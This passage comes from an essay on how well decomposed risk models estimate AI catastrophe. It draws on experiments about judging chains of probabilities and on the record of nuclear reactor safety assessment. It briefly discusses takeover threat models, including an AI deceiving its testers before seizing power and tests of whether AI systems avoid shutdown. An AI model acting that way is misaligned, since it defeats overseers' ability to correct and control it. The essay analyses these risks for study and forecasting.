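Their estimates of harm are open to change. Most of the inputs are their own judgements, scaled to match an estimate of global cybercrime damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They took the probabilities for one chain from SaferAI's ransomware model, although their scenario was a different kind of attack. When they varied just two steps of that chain within plausible ranges, its overall probability ranged from 5% to 12%.

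### Whether a rough model can be corrected

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts found problems that affect all of these models. Data are scarce, and incident reports often omit AI's role. Few specialists know enough about both AI and a field such as biology to give useful estimates. The participants suggested that superforecasters might fill some of the gap, but it is unclear whether general forecasting skill is enough for such technical questions. Simulated experts are cheaper, but using them is circular because AI systems would be making estimates about AI systems.

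Experts also have no agreed rule for when to use a fault tree, an event tree or some other structure, and two teams that choose differently will struggle to compare their results. Most models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Correcting this takes a lot of work, because five inputs have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45. With so little data, a more detailed model can just contain more guesses. Any set of scenarios also covers only part of what could happen, so many current estimates may be lower bounds, which are of limited use to a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough.

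The modellers accept most of this. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they publish them so that other experts can "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Readers can do the same with Carlsmith's six numbers, and a fault tree also lets them dispute the gates that combine the steps. A reader who thinks that ASI-PATH has an OR gate where an AND gate belongs can change it and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with a statement that AI risk is "significant".

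SaferAI ran a small test of whether reviewers catch errors. The team secretly changed three of twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave all twelve to a cybersecurity expert to review. The expert objected to all three altered figures. This is encouraging, but the test involved one person in a field with many past attacks to compare against, and spotting an altered figure doesn't show that the original was right.

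Events can also reveal errors in a cyber model. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its developers will know something is wrong. They plan to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. But the models will regularly need new benchmarks. Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's models, was useful in 2025 partly because the best systems still failed many of its tasks. By July 2026, the best systems were solving about 93% of them, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as too easy.

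A model of AI takeover gets no such feedback, because the first clear evidence that it was too optimistic might be the catastrophe itself. Researchers can still test individual steps, such as whether an AI system tries to avoid being shut down, and they can compare models that other teams have built on different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models could be useful even if their total risk estimates differ widely, provided the same safeguards reduce the risk most in each model. That agreement would be much weaker evidence if all the models had left out the same path to takeover.

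## Do people overrate or underrate chains of events? The experiments

Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of AI takeover against past takeovers, but psychologists have asked thousands of people to judge chains of events with known probabilities, or to judge the same event under two descriptions. Their experiments bear on a dispute between Carlsmith and Yudkowsky. Carlsmith says that people who judge an outcome all at once forget how many conditions it needs, while Yudkowsky says that people who multiply the probabilities of the steps get answers that are too low.

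### Judging a whole chain at once

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the series to be closer to the probabilities of its parts than it was. They therefore overestimated the chance that several things would all happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one of several would.

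For example, five independent events with an 80% chance each have only a 33% chance of all happening, so a guess near 80% is much too high. In the earlier example of ten independent paths at 3% each, a guess near 3% for the chance that at least one happens is much too low.

This bias could push a direct estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe either way. People will tend to overrate that chance if catastrophe needs six fairly likely steps, as Carlsmith thinks, and to underrate it if survival needs many things to go right, as Soares thinks.

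*Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) tested longer odds with spinners. People saw three partly black discs, each with a spinning arrow, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. There were 12 sets of discs, with correct answers of about 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%. Asking some people to imagine winning $100 if all three arrows stopped on black, or showing one group percentages instead of discs, had no consistent effect on the estimates.

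A chain can't be more probable than its least probable step, yet only 22% of the participants stayed within this limit for all 12 sets. About 23% more exceeded it only once or twice. Even these two groups, taken together, gave the 0.2% sets an average probability at least five times too high.

The participants judged single spinners fairly accurately, except that they overrated the smallest black areas. Most of the error therefore came from combining the probabilities, which people can do by multiplying instead.

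Fischhoff also varied how he split the same overall probability across the steps. Three steps of about 13% each multiply to 0.2%, and so do steps of about 1.6%, 21% and 60%. The more consistent participants gave the even chains about twice the probability of the most uneven ones. People seem to notice a very small number, so a scenario with no obviously weak step may look more likely than it is.

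Experience doesn't eliminate this overestimation. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, showed 29 students five boxes of solid and striped marbles. The students watched 40 draws from each box, then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles, either from one box or from two boxes at once. They then watched another 40 draws from each box and estimated again. On average, their estimates for single draws were 3 or 4 percentage points too high. Their estimates for pairs were 18 points too high after the first round and 17 after the second, although the students got better at ranking the pairs from least to most likely.

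Nilsson and colleagues found that most students' answers looked more like a weighted average than a product, with more weight on the less probable event. For example, averaging probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 with a weight of 0.8 on the lower number gives 0.56, but the correct answer is 0.40. An average cannot be lower than its lowest input, so someone who judged Carlsmith's chain this way would put it at 40% or more, instead of 5%. Reminding people of the separate probabilities while they made their estimates reduced the error.

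### How a story changes the estimate

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave the best-known demonstrations of the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had taken part in anti-nuclear protests. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller.

Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%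 for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate is more than three times as high, although an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could happen.

Students made the same mistake about natural disasters. They put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

These results show only that at least one number in each pair is wrong, though people often cite them as a warning against detailed stories. The 0.47% may have been too high because the story was persuasive, or the 0.14% may have been too low because forecasters asked only about a suspension didn't think of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors. So when a detailed AI scenario makes someone more worried, the details may have misled them, or the scenario may have reminded them of a real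 path they had overlooked.

The two psychologists also suggest that a cause makes a story more convincing because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than how likely both are. People's answer to the easier question then raises their answer to the harder one. Someone who reads about an AI system that deceives its testers and then seizes power may be thinking mostly about how likely the takeover would be after the deception. With a table of conditional probabilities, like Carlsmith's, the reader must also estimate the chance of the deception.

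People made the error even when money was at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Of the students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because it contained more green.

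Splitting the question did help. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of students estimated a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. It was 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and 11% with both changes. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the 65% is weak evidence of how often people make this mistake in ordinary life.

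### Missing branches

Splitting a problem into parts creates a different danger, because people may forget the parts that aren't listed. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on this, using a fault tree for a car that won't start. They describe it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 delays caused by a car failing to start and divided them among the branches. Some saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. If they had noticed that these were missing, they would have moved their share to the seventh branch.

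| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Correct share for "other", judging by the full tree | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, yet they moved only about 40% of the missing share to "other" and gave the rest to the branches they could see. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

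Slovic and colleagues compared the groups with each other, not with repair records, so the "correct" shares come from other people's answers. The full tree may have made its named branches seem too important. The original article, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), found that people thought a branch mattered more when it appeared as two branches.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the low estimates of "other". The estimates were low mainly because people didn't think of the missing causes. Some of the error came from uncertainty about which category a cause belonged to, and none came from people trusting the tree because it looked credible. A warning that the diagram is incomplete may therefore do little good unless it also helps people think of what is missing.

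This is a serious problem for the "other" branches in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, and for the "everything else" story that someone might add to a list of ways to survive. Mechanics with years of experience underestimated causes they must have seen many times, and nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AI. The same error would make catastrophe seem too unlikely if the list is of paths to catastrophe, and too likely if it is of ways to survive.

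### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler tried to explain why naming the parts of an event changes its judged probability. They proposed in *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can lead to different judgements. Each description has a level of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for its alternative, then:

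Judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking an event means replacing a general description with a list of particular cases. "Natural causes", for example, becomes "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes". The list may remind people of cases they had forgotten, and it makes the cases they had already thought of more vivid, so the total support tends to rise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "survival" a support of 4. The judged probability of catastrophe is 1/5, or 20%. Someone can change this judgment without learning anything new about AI. If they unpack catastrophe into three paths with supports of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, its support doubles and its judged probability rises to 33%. If they instead unpack survival and raise its support to 9, the judged probability of catastrophe falls to 10%.

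The theory supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, although it concerns alternatives rather than steps. Every step in a chain can fail, so a list of steps to catastrophe is also a list of ways to avoid it. Kaufman's list of 30 or so things that could go wrong with cryonics is an example of steps presented as possible failures. Splitting six steps into 24 gives people more reasons to expect the chain to fail, so the theory predicts they will think the catastrophe less likely.

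Later experiments show that unpacking doesn't always have this effect. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical examples made no difference, while listing atypical ones made an event seem less likely. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from disease. They may have thought of the usual diseases when asked the general question, while the unusual examples may have narrowed their attention.

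*Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could easily have thought of the details themselves. The longer descriptions were harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable.

People's probabilities for all the possibilities sometimes add up to less than 1 instead of more, as Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*. In one case, some people judged how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others judged the reverse. Both groups gave low figures because neither knew much that favoured the answer it was asked about.

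A list of paths to catastrophe could therefore raise or lower a reader's estimate of the risk. Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of solar panels replacing farmland may alert some readers to a danger they had missed, while others may find it so odd that they think extinction less likely.

### Random noise and long products

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, think that people reason according to probability theory but make random mistakes. In their model, a person estimates an event's probability by recalling past episodes and counting how many include the event. Each time, there is a small chance, d, of misreading an episode, either by seeing the event where it was absent or by missing it where it was present. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is:

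P + d − 2dP

The mistakes are random, but they don't cancel out. When an event is rare, there are many more chances to count it wrongly than to miss it, so the average estimate is too high. When an event is common, the average estimate is too low. If d is 0.05, a true probability of 95% is estimated at 90.5% on average, 5% is estimated at 9.5%, and 50% stays the same.

The model also gives a reason why people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole. If an event has n parts that can't occur together, the average excess is (n − 1) × d. With five parts and d at 0.05, that is 20 percentage points.

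Costello and Watts apply the model to simple probabilities and not to conditional ones. If it did hold for the steps of a chain, the effect on six equal steps, with d at 0.05 and independent mistakes, would be:

| True probability of each step | True probability of the chain | Average result of multiplying six estimates | Average direct estimate of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.5% | 54.9% | 71.2% |
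| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 0.006% | 0.015% | 5.0% |

Multiplying the steps' probabilities works badly when every step is very likely, as Yudkowsky says. But it works much better than direct judgement when the chain is improbable, because with this much noise direct estimates can't average less than 5%.

The correction to the published AI estimates is small for Carlsmith and larger for Soares. Carlsmith's six figures lie on both sides of 50%, so the errors mostly cancel, and removing noise of d = 0.05 raises his total from 5.1% to 5.6%. With the same noise, a direct estimate of a 5.6% risk would average about 10%. Removing the noise from Soares's three steps raises his total from 77% to 89%. A noisy direct estimate would average 85%, which is closer to the corrected total than his original 77%. These figures use the highest noise level that fits the estimates, since at that level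 even a certain event gets an average estimate of 95%.

So noise can't settle the argument between Carlsmith and Soares. Multiplying the steps' probabilities understates the risk a good deal if Soares is roughly right, but hardly at all if Carlsmith is.

The evidence for the noise model comes from combinations of estimates in which the errors should cancel. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero. In two experiments, Costello and Watts calculated this expression from people's estimates and found that it averaged very close to zero, even though the separate estimates were biased. They argue that this would be a strange coincidence if people relied on rules of thumb that ignore probability theory.

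The marble experiment gives some evidence against the model. If random mistakes cause the conjunction fallacy, students who gave less consistent answers to repeated questions should have committed it more often. Nilsson and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two, although 29 students is a small sample. The simple model also doesn't explain the Istanbul forecasters' estimates. Equal noise in both groups would obscure the difference between a suspension and an invasion with a suspension, but it wouldn't give the less probable event a higher average estimate.

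### When splitting improves accuracy

Most of these experiments test whether people's estimates are consistent with one another, not whether they are accurate. A forecaster could give perfectly consistent probabilities that were all too low.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested whether people estimate a quantity more accurately directly or by multiplying its parts. For example, someone might estimate how many cups of coffee a country drinks in a year by multiplying its population by the share who drink coffee and the number of cups each drinker has a year. MacGregor and Armstrong expected multiplying parts to help mainly when the answer was extreme, such as a number in the millions, and people were very unsure of it.

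MacGregor and Armstrong reanalyzed two earlier studies and found that splitting estimates into parts improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not for six others. They then ran new experiments with 10 problems and 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates, and again found that splitting helped with extreme and uncertain quantities.

The risk of AI catastrophe is uncertain, but it may not be extreme in this sense. If it is one in a million, people probably have as little feel for it as for a very large number, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps should help. If it is between 5% and 80%, the problem may be more like the six problems where splitting did not help. The comparison is loose, because the experiments were about quantities rather than probabilities.

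In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors in the parts. If a forecaster sets three of six steps 20% too low and the other three 25% too high, the errors cancel exactly. If all six are 20% too low, the product is about a quarter of what it should be. General optimism can lower every estimate in this way, and making each step smaller and easier to estimate won't remove it.

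*Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) gives a more favourable figure, reporting that splitting had reduced forecasting errors by 35% in earlier research. But that article is about time series, which forecasters can split into a current level and a rate of change and later check against the data. Forecasters of AI takeover have no such series.

### From marbles to AI

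The spinners and marble boxes were independent, so multiplying their ordinary probabilities gave the right answer. The steps to an AI catastrophe probably share causes, and an experiment with independent spinners can't test Yudkowsky's main criticism, that forecasters don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough. In the example of two equally likely worlds, people who overrated the chain by averaging its steps would have come closer to the truth than people who multiplied the six averages.

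The closest evidence for Yudkowsky's charge is research from the 1960s that Costello and Watts mention. It found that when people revised probabilities in response to new data, their estimates stayed too close to the middle of the scale. A forecaster who reacts the same way to an imagined surprise will give the later steps too low a probability whenever the surprise should have made them nearly certain. But the people in those studies saw real data, and imagining an event may affect people differently.

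Most of the chains were also much shorter than those in AI scenarios. The marble problems had two events and the spinner problems three, and people could understand every part at a glance. In an AI scenario the steps themselves are uncertain, and good arithmetic can't make up for poor inputs. The finding about missing branches probably applies best to AI scenarios, since it held for experts in their own field and didn't depend on anyone multiplying probabilities.

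A more direct test would use political or technological events that need several steps and will be settled within a year or two. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to estimate either the whole outcome or each conditional step, then score both groups against what happened. They would need many such events, including some with strongly connected steps.

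## Do detailed risk models miss what matters? The nuclear record

In the car experiment, mechanics overlooked what was missing from a fault tree with only seven branches. Nuclear engineers have spent half a century building trees with thousands of branches, and reactors have had several serious accidents in that time. Their record tests whether careful models include the paths that matter and allow properly for common causes.

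### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission could only ask experts how likely a catastrophic reactor accident was, and they put it at about one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

In 1972 a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. The project took about 70 person-years of work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken it over, published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

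The team drew event trees that started from failures such as a burst cooling pipe and produced thousands of possible accident paths. Nobody had data on how often whole safety systems failed in real emergencies, so the team used fault trees to estimate those failure rates from data on pumps, valves, operator errors and maintenance mistakes. Then they combined the probabilities of all the paths that ended in a melted core.

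The total came to about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, which the team thought could be up to five times too high or too low. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, this meant one core melt every 200 years on average. The team also estimated that these reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 or more Americans.

Rasmussen's team conceded that they could not prove they had included every accident, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total much. Their confidence was reasonable because a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. Physicists know what makes fuel melt, so the team could work back from that one event. Someone listing paths to an AI catastrophe has no single event like this to work back from.

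### What the reviewers found

Critics attacked the study so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside group, including both critics and defenders, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more widely. They thought the study had made discussion of reactor safety more rational and was good at showing which accidents mattered most. For example, the study's team had traced the largest contribution to core melt in one type of reactor to a check valve problem, and plants with that problem had already dealt with it.

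They had much less confidence in the numbers. They could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. Some probability distributions rested on only a few observations, and the team had lost track of some uncertainties during the calculation. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. Many of those lacked an automatic pump shutdown that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely in the reactor studied.

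An error range that is too narrow can lead to an underestimate of the mean risk, even if the median is right. The study reported medians and assumed that the uncertainty followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. If the range extends a factor of five either side of the median, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If it extends a factor of 30, the mean is 8.5 times the median, so a median of 1 in 20,000 implies a mean risk of about 1 in 2,400.

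The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, had also reviewed the study. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error ranges were too narrow, but concluded that the study's risk figures were most likely 12 times too high and at most four times too low. The NRC was more cautious, and Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014) quotes its statement that it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable.

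### Two generators and one flood

Suppose a reactor has two backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a delivery of contaminated fuel. The common cause then has a probability of 0.1%, and each generator has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself:

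P(both fail) = 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108

This is about 1 in 900, or 11 times the figure for independent failures, and the common cause accounts for more than 90% of it. An analyst who assumes independence would calculate that adding a third generator cuts the risk to one in a million. But if the flood or bad fuel would disable that one too, the actual risk only falls from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Moving the generators to higher ground might reduce the risk much more.

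Engineers call the shared fraction of failures, here a tenth, the beta factor. Common causes produce most joint failures once the beta factor exceeds the failure probability of a single component. When components are very reliable, even a small beta factor can therefore make the calculation wrong. If each generator fails one time in 1,000, a beta factor of just over 0.1% is enough.

Early reactor estimates ignored failures that disable several subsystems at once. Raju describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, because three major subsystems would all have to fail and each would do so only once in 100 years. If 1% of those failures had disabled all three subsystems, the estimate would have been about 1 in 10,000 per year.

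Rasmussen's team did allow for common causes, but sometimes by a strange method. For one type of reactor, they estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000, so if rods fail independently, all three would fail one time in a trillion. If the other two also fail in 1% of the cases where one does, all three would fail one time in a million. The team used the geometric mean of these two figures, which is one in a billion.

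Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurd, and there was no evidence that the true figure lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times as high. The study's estimate for the whole shutdown system was off by much less. NRC staff later got a figure four or five times the study's, using a case in which a test at a German reactor had found the system inoperable.

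In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was looking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the sealing around some electrical cables. Cables for supposedly separate safety systems ran close together, so the fire was a common cause that disabled several systems at once. The operators kept the core covered with water with pumps that were not part of the emergency cooling system.

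The fire is therefore evidence of errors in both directions. Lewis and colleagues doubted the study's conclusion that fires add almost nothing to the total risk. But they also counted the operators' improvisation as a reason the study might be too pessimistic, because its team could not quantify people's ability to adapt during an accident.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about one in 100 billion. But the failures had a common cause, so the relevant probability was that of a tsunami high enough to flood the generators.

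Risk models of modern nuclear plants are much more detailed than that. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland with 21,730 basic events, 350 groups of components that might fail from a common cause, and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. But even this model depends on someone's estimate of how often extreme floods and earthquakes occur, and adding more detail about the generators cannot correct that estimate.

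The same tsunami also flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant. One of its four external power lines survived, and the operators prevented any core damage. A model of the two plants would have needed to include both the tsunami as a common cause and the skill and luck that prevented a second disaster.

### Three Mile Island

About six months after the review, in March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial core melt. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down as intended. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. The operators mistakenly thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

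Rasmussen's team had anticipated much of this. They had found that small leaks, human errors and "transients" (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down) contributed a lot to the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC still gave these problems too little attention in its research and regulation. This suggests that the regulator's failure to act on the model did more harm than any gap in it.

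But the team had not predicted this particular accident. The two reactors they had studied came from other manufacturers. Fault trees at the time also mostly treated human error as failing to do something necessary, such as opening a valve. The operators at Three Mile Island instead deliberately turned down a safety system that was working. To predict that, an analyst has to imagine how the situation will look to someone who has misunderstood it.

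The accident did little to test the estimate of 1 in 20,000. By the time of the review, reactors of this general type had run for a combined total of about 659 years. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was 3%. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, it was 15%. As with Silver's 2% forecast for Trump, the surprise is only weak evidence that the method was bad.

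Even so, the study's reputation improved. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history with almost the same title as the original, describes the study as losing relevance until a major accident made it relevant again.

### Predicted and observed accidents

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, they should have had 0.76 core melts. How badly that prediction failed depends on which accidents and reactors are counted. Raju includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. The last column below assumes that accidents are independent and happen at a constant rate.

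| Accidents counted | Number | Observed frequency per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true figure is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States only: Three Mile Island | 1 | 1 in 3,840 | 17% |
| World: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 5,100 | 4% |
| The same, plus Saint-Laurent (twice) and Greifswald | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.01% |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.0001% |

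Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately makes sense for measuring how often reactors melt down, because each one adds its own years of operation to the total. But it exaggerates the evidence against the prediction, since one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The worldwide counts also include designs, such as Chernobyl's, that are very different from the two American reactors Rasmussen's team studied. The American record alone is compatible with their estimate.

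Raju was mainly testing the much lower figures that manufacturers claim for new designs. Areva put the frequency of core damage at about 7 in 10 million per reactor-year for one design, and Westinghouse at about 5 in 10 million for another. Raju calculates that, even if Fukushima counts as one accident, the worldwide record rules out a frequency of 1 in 10 million with near certainty. He reaches much the same conclusion after allowing for safety standards that improve exponentially and differ between regions. The record is strong evidence that reactors as a group have had accidents far more often than once in 10 million reactor-years, but weaker evidence about a new design, because the accidents all happened to older ones.

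Other researchers made similar estimates soon after Fukushima, and staff at the NRC collected them:

| Estimate | Reactors included | Core-damage frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | Boiling-water reactors with two types of containment | 1 in 500 |
| Cochran, 2011 | World | 1 in 1,250 |
| Cochran, 2012 | World, with fewer accidents counted | 1 in 2,500 |
| Gallucci, 2012 | World, coastal sites | 1 in 3,300 |
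| Kaiser, 2012 | World | 1 in 5,000 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | World | 1 in 5,000 |
| Gallucci, 2012 | United States, inland sites | 1 in 10,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 20, although they all draw on much the same history. The highest comes from only three meltdowns, all at Fukushima, in 1,900 reactor-years.

The NRC staff object that pooling reactors like this treats them as identical and unchanging. Modelled core-damage frequencies for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by a factor of about 20, and owners have made many safety improvements since the early accidents. The staff still see some value in the global figures, because a large gap between them and the modelled frequencies should prompt modellers to re-examine their methods.

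Recent models of American plants give a typical core damage frequency of about 1 in 20,000, the same as the 1975 study. The staff call this largely a coincidence, because the 1975 study did not put numbers on core damage from earthquakes or from fires and floods inside the plant. Their statistical estimate from the one American accident is about 1 in 3,000, with a plausible range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. So the American record cannot show whether the models are right or several times too low.

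### Learning from near misses

Near misses are much more common than meltdowns, so they provide more data. For each one, analysts estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage. Ten near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1% chance of core damage, would give a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

Wheatley and colleagues used this method on American reactors and found that the frequency had fallen by a factor of about 100 since Three Mile Island. They conclude that the recent record supports the models' figures of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 for plants with very good safety systems and little exposure to natural disasters. Across 400 reactors, these two rates would mean an average of one core-damage accident every 25 years and every 250 years, respectively.

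This result is a good reason not to apply the historical accident rate to today's reactors. But it does not test the models independently, because most of the probabilities assigned to the American near misses came from models of the same kind. If those models underestimate how easily a near miss could have become a disaster, the new figure will be too low. Wheatley and colleagues accept that the figure may not fully capture rare, extreme accidents. They also report that the NRC's models did not include 30% of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010. Some of those gaps may have been minor, but this is the most direct evidence that detailed models are still incomplete.

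Two of the same researchers, Wheatley and Sornette, had earlier analyzed 174 nuclear accidents statistically with Benjamin Sovacool. According to WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, they estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Three Mile Island within ten years, and warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

### Deliberate caution and faulty sums

Some modelling habits make accidents look too likely. The NRC staff explain that analysts often begin with pessimistic assumptions about every path and refine only the paths that then look important. This saves work, but the pessimistic figures left in the rest of the model can mislead someone who later uses it for another purpose. An NRC advisory committee warned that regulators who add their own safety margins to an already pessimistic estimate may deceive themselves or waste resources.

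Rasmussen's team also made some accidents look more likely by "smoothing" their results. They sorted releases of radioactivity by size and added to each category 10% of the probability of its neighboring categories. For some rare kinds of release, almost all of the final probability came from this adjustment. Lewis and colleagues called the procedure "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the risk. Its overall effect was small.

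The usual way of calculating large trees, which relies on minimal cut sets, adds errors of its own. In *Can We Trust PSA?*, Epstein and Rauzy compared it with an exact method on a large nuclear model containing 181 accident sequences and found that it gave wrong results in a "significant proportion" of cases. They tested only one model, so they could not say how common the problem is.

One source of error is adding up the cut sets' probabilities without subtracting the overlaps. For a system that fails if any three of its six parts fail, each with an independent 10% chance, this gives 2% instead of the correct 1.6%.

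A large model can also have too many cut sets to calculate, so software discards the least likely ones, which always makes the estimate too low. In an example from Epstein and Rauzy, the software keeps a thousand cut sets, each with a probability of one in a billion, and discards a million that are each 100 times less likely. The discarded cut sets add up to ten in a million, compared with one in a million for those it keeps.

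### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these estimates assume that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is not. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts that probability at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from a possible flaw in the argument, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

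A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In hospitals, where a dose error can kill a patient, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve one.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a model error. They understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was about two to four times as powerful as they had predicted. A calculation error lost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected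 metric ones.

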